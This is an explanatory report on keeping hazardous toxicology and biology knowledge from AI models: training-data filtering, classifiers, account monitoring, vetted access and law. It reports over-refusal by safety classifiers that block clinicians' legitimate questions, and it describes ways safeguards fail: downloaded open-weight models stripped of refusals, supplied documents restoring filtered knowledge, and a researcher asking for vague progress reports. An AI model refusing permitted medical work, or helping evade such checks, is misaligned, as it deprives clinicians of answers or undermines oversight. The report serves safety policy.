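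| Share of data treated as sensitive | Loss of accuracy on sensitive molecules | Loss of accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

A loss above 100% means that the model's order was slightly backwards. The method works best when only a small part of the dataset is sensitive. Deleting the sensitive molecules did not reduce accuracy on them at the 10% and 50% settings, and at 90% the results varied too much to show a trend. Campbell and colleagues conclude that deletion is ineffective, but "unpredictable" may be a fairer description, since deletion sometimes gave one of the best available compromises in their own analysis of the trade-offs.

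Feature noise pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, so a model trained on altered toxicity data could rate a very poisonous molecule as moderately poisonous. Drug developers most need to discard such molecules, and the losses in the right-hand column don't include this safety risk. Anyone who shares altered data should label it and give drug developers a controlled way to check candidates against the originals. The researchers have not yet tested the method on chemical weapons data, little of which is public, and they accept that a state could generate its own data.

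### Filtering text for language models

LLMs learn from hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so training-data filtering uses software to remove selected material before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

1. **Define the hazardous category.** The team used the subjects covered by the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.
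2. **Classify the documents.** An LLM drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on those subjects. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then judge the rest by their meaning.
3. **Remove the hazardous ones.** The strictest version skipped the second check and dropped every document the word list had caught, 8.4% of the main training set. A more lenient version used both checks in the last phase of training, which cut the share removed from that phase from 9.4% to 5%.
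4. **Train a model and test it.** The team trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text and compared them.

A model can pass a multiple-choice test without having the knowledge it is meant to measure. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

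Two other experiments removed different material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) targeted all four CBRN categories, including chemical weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical content while trying to keep biology. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for dangerous abilities because their models were too small to have any worth measuring.

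| Experiment | Material removed | Effect on that knowledge | Effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Fell to chance when the model could not compare options | No noticeable loss outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | No significant loss, including in ordinary chemistry and biology |
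| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Fell to about chance on two medical examinations | Slight loss in biology |

Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, measured against chance. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 12% and the filtered one about 8%. The filter therefore removed a third of a small amount of knowledge, and the combined score doesn't show how much of that was chemistry. The classifier that best identified hazardous documents in a set written by LLMs did worse on real training text, where adding it as a second check slightly raised the hazardous score.

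O'Brien's team also tried training models on false biology, much as Campbell and colleagues had altered chemical data. It didn't help, and often increased the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. Corrupting a numerical trend seems easier than teaching a language model a consistent set of falsehoods.

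Rathi and Radford's main advance was to filter tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, instead of whole documents. A token filter can hide one paragraph of an article, while a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. Both methods worked better as models grew, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through.

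### Separating toxicology from medicine

Rathi and Radford's success also shows a risk for clinical pharmacology. Their filtered models' answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A filter that defined hazardous toxicology too broadly could similarly damage a model's knowledge of antidotes and drug interactions.

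Hazardous toxicology is harder to separate from clinical toxicology than medicine is from biology, because the two kinds of toxicology share the names of substances, the organs they damage and the doses that matter, while medicine and biology differ in much of their vocabulary. Even on the easier task, Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and they found that small increases in a low error rate made filtering much less effective.

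Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents with real production details and 50,000 ordinary ones about poisoning and drug safety. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones will remove 2,500 ordinary documents and still miss 50 hazardous ones. A stricter setting might catch 99% and wrongly flag 20%, which would leave only 10 hazardous documents but remove 10,000 ordinary ones.

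Filtering out hazardous data would weaken a model's knowledge of rare poisonings more than of common ones, and doctors are most likely to need help with the rare ones. Thousands of documents explain how to treat an opioid overdose, so a model could lose a fifth of them and still learn the treatment. A rare poisoning may appear in only two or three case reports, and a filter could remove them all.

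The existing experiments could easily have missed a loss of pharmacology or toxicology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pooled 53 subjects, only a few of them medical, into one general score. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues reported separate results for either field. A developer planning to filter toxicology text should compare the filtered and unfiltered models on real poison-centre questions, including rare cases.

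A newer method makes the removal reversible. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) confined each kind of sensitive knowledge to its own module, a group of artificial neurons that the developer can delete or leave in place. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 (2⁴) versions of a model. A hospital could in principle receive a version with toxicology while the public received one without it.

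Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the main test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, and included no module for chemistry or toxicology. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model, and it warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Knowledge of toxic doses is a likely example.

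### Documents supplied later

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well, although they lacked the knowledge to answer from memory. Filtering therefore offers little protection once a model can search the web or a user can supply the relevant document. A method applied after training, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, reduced the models' ability to use supplied documents. No combination of defences withstood both supplied documents and further training on hazardous text.

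O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in this situation, because a person who can find the document could read it without help. That is true of experts but less true of beginners, since novices in the trial of computer-based biology problems did far better with models than with the internet alone.

The same weakness is useful in a hospital. Liu, Ding and colleagues' prescription-checking model made far fewer mistakes once it had the official package insert. Connecting a model to a drug reference could similarly restore much of what a toxicology filter had removed, since the reference contains antidotes and toxic doses but not production methods. This would work only if the model still had enough general medical knowledge to understand the reference. Rathi and Radford's models, which had lost almost all medical knowledge, could repeat medical terms from a question but rarely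 used them correctly.

### Why filtering matters most for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals or run it without screening. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory that led the experiment, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only where the developer monitors use. If a model never learned the hazardous knowledge, it is missing from every copy.

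An attacker can try to train a filtered model on the kind of material that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand. The researchers admit that this is not a large amount and that training for longer would cost little. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good material, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. In toxicology, textbooks would supply the clinical material cheaply, but detailed text on production would be harder to obtain.

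Some companies already filter hazardous material out of their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the effect. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server therefore has to run its own tests to find out whether filtering also removed useful toxicology.

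O'Brien, one of the experiment's lead researchers, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models improve, and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. The concern is reasonable because a model that reasons better needs fewer facts in its training data and can do more with a document it is given.

### Graded access to datasets

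Filtering by one developer doesn't stop someone else from training a model on the same data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data themselves, using five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover viruses, from general genetic patterns to data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity.

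The controls, which include identity checks, records of who used the data and limits on bulk downloads, become stricter at each level. The most sensitive data would stay in a trusted research environment, where approved researchers send in programs to analyse the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

Bloomfield and colleagues base the proposal on models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral data out of the training of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, made them worse at tasks involving viruses. Later training on viruses that infect humans improved Evo 2's predictions again, so withholding data from a model helps only while other people can't obtain the data. Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed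 guidance on which data are risky and have to make their best guess.

Hanke and colleagues want the levels to trigger a review of risks and benefits before anyone builds a model with restricted data. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished tools, matching the checks on users to each tool's risk.

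Restrictions could cause dangerous delays in an emergency. The proposal would lift them for data on a major outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that someone must first recognise the outbreak as major. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Poison centres might need toxicity data within hours if a contaminated medicine or an unfamiliar street drug began killing people.

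The levels restrict only viral data, so all data on toxins and toxic chemicals falls into level 0. That fits the scheme's focus on pandemics but leaves toxicology without an equivalent. Campbell and colleagues suggest starting from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals and having experts and the public regularly revise the boundaries. A toxicology scheme built on that idea could keep drug-safety records, antidote studies and poisoning cases open to everyone, and restrict new measurements on chemicals that have no medical use. It could do little about older toxicity data, which people may already have copied.

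## Refusals, monitoring, vetted access and the law

People will still ask a model about drugs and poisons, whatever its developer leaves out of training. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check each request as it arrives, monitor accounts over time and give some users fuller answers than others. The law now requires the largest developers to manage and report some of these risks, but lets them decide which questions about poisons a model should answer.

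### What happens to a request

A hospital pharmacist might ask a chatbot how much of a sedative is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. The model itself has learned to decline some requests. Its developer trained it on examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, which changed its parameters so that it refuses similar requests.

A separate classifier also checks the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for restricted help or when the main model produces a harmful answer. Anthropic can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a conversation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, so the pharmacist would still get a reply.

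Account monitoring examines many messages together. A question about a toxic dose is ordinary on its own, but it would look suspicious after weeks of questions about producing and dispersing the drug. Human investigators examine suspicious accounts and can ban them or alert the authorities. Any of these measures can fail, so companies use several at once.

Anthropic uses a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to teach the classifier which biology requests to allow. It also adds a safety margin by having the classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless. A wider margin blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of clinicians' harmless ones.

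### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose people send a model 10 million pharmacology queries, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, although the filter is right about 99.9% of all queries. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps, but the numbers remain lopsided:

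| Harmless queries wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

If the filter blocks every query it flags, about 10,000 people with legitimate questions get no answer. If staff instead review each alarm for five minutes, they will spend more than 800 hours to find nine harmful queries, and a doctor treating an overdose can't wait for a review. Companies can therefore reserve human review for accounts with other warning signs. If a check of each account's history clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine true ones, reviewers will have about 108 cases to read, which is manageable.

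An average false-alarm rate of 0.1% also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million queries concern poisoning, and 8,000 of the false alarms fall on them. The filter then blocks 16% of questions about poisoning but rarely affects other users. A developer that reports only the average would miss this, as would a hospital that tested the model on general medical questions.

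### How often models over-refuse

Measured refusal rates can be much higher than the one in the example. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of medical examination questions. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and says it expected many false positives. It accepted these rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

In August 2026 Anthropic updated the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. If the 17.4% rate reflected the original classifier and fell by the same proportion, it would now be about 2.6%. That estimate is uncertain because examination questions differ from ordinary traffic and because Anthropic has described the reduction in two slightly different ways. The August announcement applies the 85% to biology-related fallbacks in general, whereas Anthropic's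 *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A relative reduction also doesn't show how many legitimate questions the classifier still diverts.

Toxicology has benefited least. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would handle more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical tasks, but would still pass questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design to Opus 5. Treating a poisoned patient is both a clinical task and toxicology, and Anthropic did not say in the announcement which rule applies. A poison centre would have to find out by testing the model on its own questions.

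Drug research has the same difficulty. To develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the early requests in such a project could not distinguish a researcher who wanted a medicine from one who wanted a poison.

### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the company's account of the five biology cases it made public in September. All the users appear to have been working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

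| Research subject | What Anthropic observed | What it inferred | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | A request for help with a grant application to make the virus more transmissible, for work at a military institute | The research had gone beyond a proposal | Blocked the grant requests, but later allowed help with editing |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks about planning experiments and analysing data | The research group probably had samples of the virus | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
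| Poxviruses | A full grant application, which Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one | Allowed the work because it focused on weakening the virus |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers among the stated goals | The system could also design harmful compounds | Largely allowed the work |
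| Toxins | Computer redesign of several toxins, and an instruction to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | The researcher was deliberately obscuring what the work involved | Largely allowed the work |

Anthropic's observations are stronger evidence than its inferences, because it could read the messages but not see the laboratories. It inferred from labels and descriptions in the researcher's shared data that the bird flu group had samples. The vague progress reports may be meant to conceal the work, but scientists also leave out details to protect unpublished research.

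None of the cases measures uplift, because nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic estimates that its weaker models gave the bird flu researcher limited, mainly clerical help, but that help included designing studies. The poxvirus case is harder to dismiss, since Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common such work is. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers use its models for dual-use work, but says they don't show an imminent biological threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report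 before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The findings are worrying, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

### Safeguards built for novices

The venom and toxin cases are the closest to pharmacology, and in both the classifier worked as designed. Its purpose was to keep novices from information about known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was mainly concerned about people with a basic scientific education. The researchers in these cases were experts designing new compounds that might become medicines, so their work largely fell outside what the classifier was built to block.

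Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their main concern was pandemics rather than chemical attacks. These are opinions, but they help explain why developers built their safeguards as they did.

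A classifier strict enough to block the venom project would also block much of the search for new painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both enable the benefits and prevent the harm when it can't identify the user's intent, and that the only safe approach is to limit advanced biology to trusted users.

The cases support the conclusion about classifiers better than the one about trusted users. At least some of these researchers had credible institutions behind them, so they might have passed a check of identity and employment. A vetting scheme would have excluded them mainly because of their country or employer. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from regions it does not serve, and it did not have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable. That harder question would have arisen if the same project had come from a university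 in a supported country.

Even an honest applicant may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Vetting can establish who someone is and whether an institution oversees their work, but it is much weaker evidence of how someone else will use the results.

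### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes that give approved users fuller help with biology.

| | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Life-science professionals, initially at a limited set of US organisations | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission |
| Who checks | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | OpenAI |
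| What users get | Models including Mythos 5.1, with looser biology safeguards | OpenAI's main models for approved life-science work |
| Who is left out | Organisations elsewhere, until the scheme expands, and the general public | People without an organisation to apply for them |

On Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, research questions in the life sciences still go to an Opus model. Biology and chemistry researchers on Anthropic's discounted plan for academic and nonprofit scientists can also use only Opus-class models for their work. Anthropic says that rare-disease projects funded by its grants may be eligible for exemptions from the biology classifiers.

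OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can withdraw access at any time. Approved uses include clinical and public-health work, so a hospital or poison centre could reasonably apply, although the list does not name toxicology. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, must apply separately.

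OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. It acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Large research institutions can meet the conditions for vetted access more easily than the people who treat most poisonings. A university hospital probably has someone who can oversee access, but a family doctor working alone does not. Approval also takes time, so a hospital would have to enrol before an emergency. Poison centres could reduce the problem by holding the approved access, since smaller hospitals already call them for advice. This would work only in countries that have poison centres and are covered by the schemes.

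Monitoring is also difficult in medicine because someone must keep records of conversations, and hospitals have to protect patients' privacy. For business customers, Anthropic plans to store the records on the customer's own cloud systems, where the customer would by default do any human review. A hospital could use this arrangement to catch an employee misusing the model, but it would be less effective against misuse by the institution itself, which Anthropic feared in some of the five cases.

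### When nobody can watch: the Aloe models

Classifiers, monitoring and vetting all depend on someone running the model responsibly. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they released four open-weight medical models, adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and described in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*. They argued that open models make medical AI easier to inspect and available to more people.

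In its risk assessment, the team lists access to information about dangerous substances as one of three main risks. Like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the team warns that models make public information easier to use. It also assumes that physical materials are far harder to obtain than information about them.

To reduce the risk, the team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the safer one. The team then tested the models with prompts designed to produce unsafe answers and used another AI model to judge the replies.

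| Base model | Unsafe answers, standard version | Unsafe answers, Aloe version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 14% | 8% |

The training roughly halved unsafe answers from the large models but did little for the small ones, one of which got worse. Small models need less powerful computers, so a small clinic or a person acting alone could run them most easily. The test covered subjects from hate speech to cybersecurity, with no separate result for poisons. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report minimal over-refusal in a separate evaluation.

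They accept that this kind of training is not enough, and list other defences that are harder to apply to a model anyone can download:

| Defence | After the model is downloaded |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Comes with the model, but users can remove it |
| Safety classifier | Works only if whoever runs the model also runs the classifier |
| Limits on the number of requests | Depend on whoever runs the model |
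| Restricting sensitive training data to licensed users | Works only if the data are not already public |

The last defence conflicts with the project's openness. The team released the Aloe models under a research-only licence, which can forbid misuse but not detect or prevent it. The team also published the training data and the full recipe so that others could reproduce the models.

Publishing Aloe may still have added little danger. The risk assessment compares it with libraries and websites, but the more useful comparison is with the Llama and Qwen models that people could already download. On medical examination questions, the Aloe versions beat the standard versions by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Those scores give no sign that the extra training greatly changed what the models knew, though they don't measure hazardous knowledge.

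Some of the proposed safeguards would also make the models less useful. The risk assessment suggests restricting dose calculations and referring users to professionals to discourage people from treating themselves. Clinicians may need those calculations, however, and according to the assessment, people in many parts of the world may have no other source of medical advice. A hospital running Aloe could set different rules for clinicians and patients, but the original developers can't do so for every copy.

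### What the law requires

The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind states, which in turn make it a crime under national law to develop these weapons, whether or not AI is used. Newer rules apply to AI developers, laboratories and companies that make DNA to order.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | Binding |
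| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | A detailed way of meeting those duties | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
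| US select agent rules | Laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins | Register, screen staff and secure the material | Binding |
| US policy on dangerous research (2024) | Institutions with federal research funding | Review risky experiments in advance | Condition of funding; a 2025 order called for a replacement |
| US framework for DNA orders (2024) | Buyers using federal research funds | Use suppliers that screen orders | Condition of funding; a 2025 order called for a revision |

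The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's explanatory text mentions chemical and biological weapons among the risks, and they are one of four risks that every signatory to the code of practice's safety chapter must assess. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

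Most specialised medical models fall below the EU threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Adapting an existing model adds very little to that total. Aloe, for example, was adapted using 1.8 billion tokens, roughly 1/8,000 as many. A model that exceeds the threshold is subject to the systemic-risk duties even if its weights are published.

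California's law covers the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. An attack that killed as many people as died in the Moscow theatre would count. But the law excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Much of clinical toxicology, including the toxic doses in standard references, would probably be excluded. The law does not require a model to refuse questions about such doses.

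Bettelheim and Owens wrote in September 2026 that AI companies consulted federal officials about risks voluntarily, and that calls were growing for the federal government to review new models itself. Gounder (2026) says in *Anthropic report* that there are no legal guardrails against potentially harmful use. That is too strong, given the criminal law on weapons and the duties in California and the EU. Her narrower point, that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked and disclosed the five cases, is more persuasive, because laws that require reports of serious incidents would not obviously cover research that had harmed nobody.

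Laboratory rules cover part of toxicology. The select agent rules cover certain toxins above set amounts but exempt approved medicines that contain them, so a clinic can use a toxin-based drug without registering as a high-security laboratory. The 2024 policy on dangerous research also covers listed toxins, but it applies through funding, so a privately funded laboratory can fall outside it. In May 2025, a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties, until a replacement policy was ready. In September 2026, Gounder still listed federal rules for risky research among the gaps.

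A company that screens DNA orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, and the 2024 US framework applied only to purchases made with federal research money. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU. Screening can catch an order for the gene that encodes a protein toxin, but not the production of an ordinary toxic chemical, which doesn't require ordering DNA. Chemicals are instead covered by export controls and by the laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate those export controls, publishes lists of chemicals and toxins of concern, but the lists bind exporters only in countries that have written them into law.
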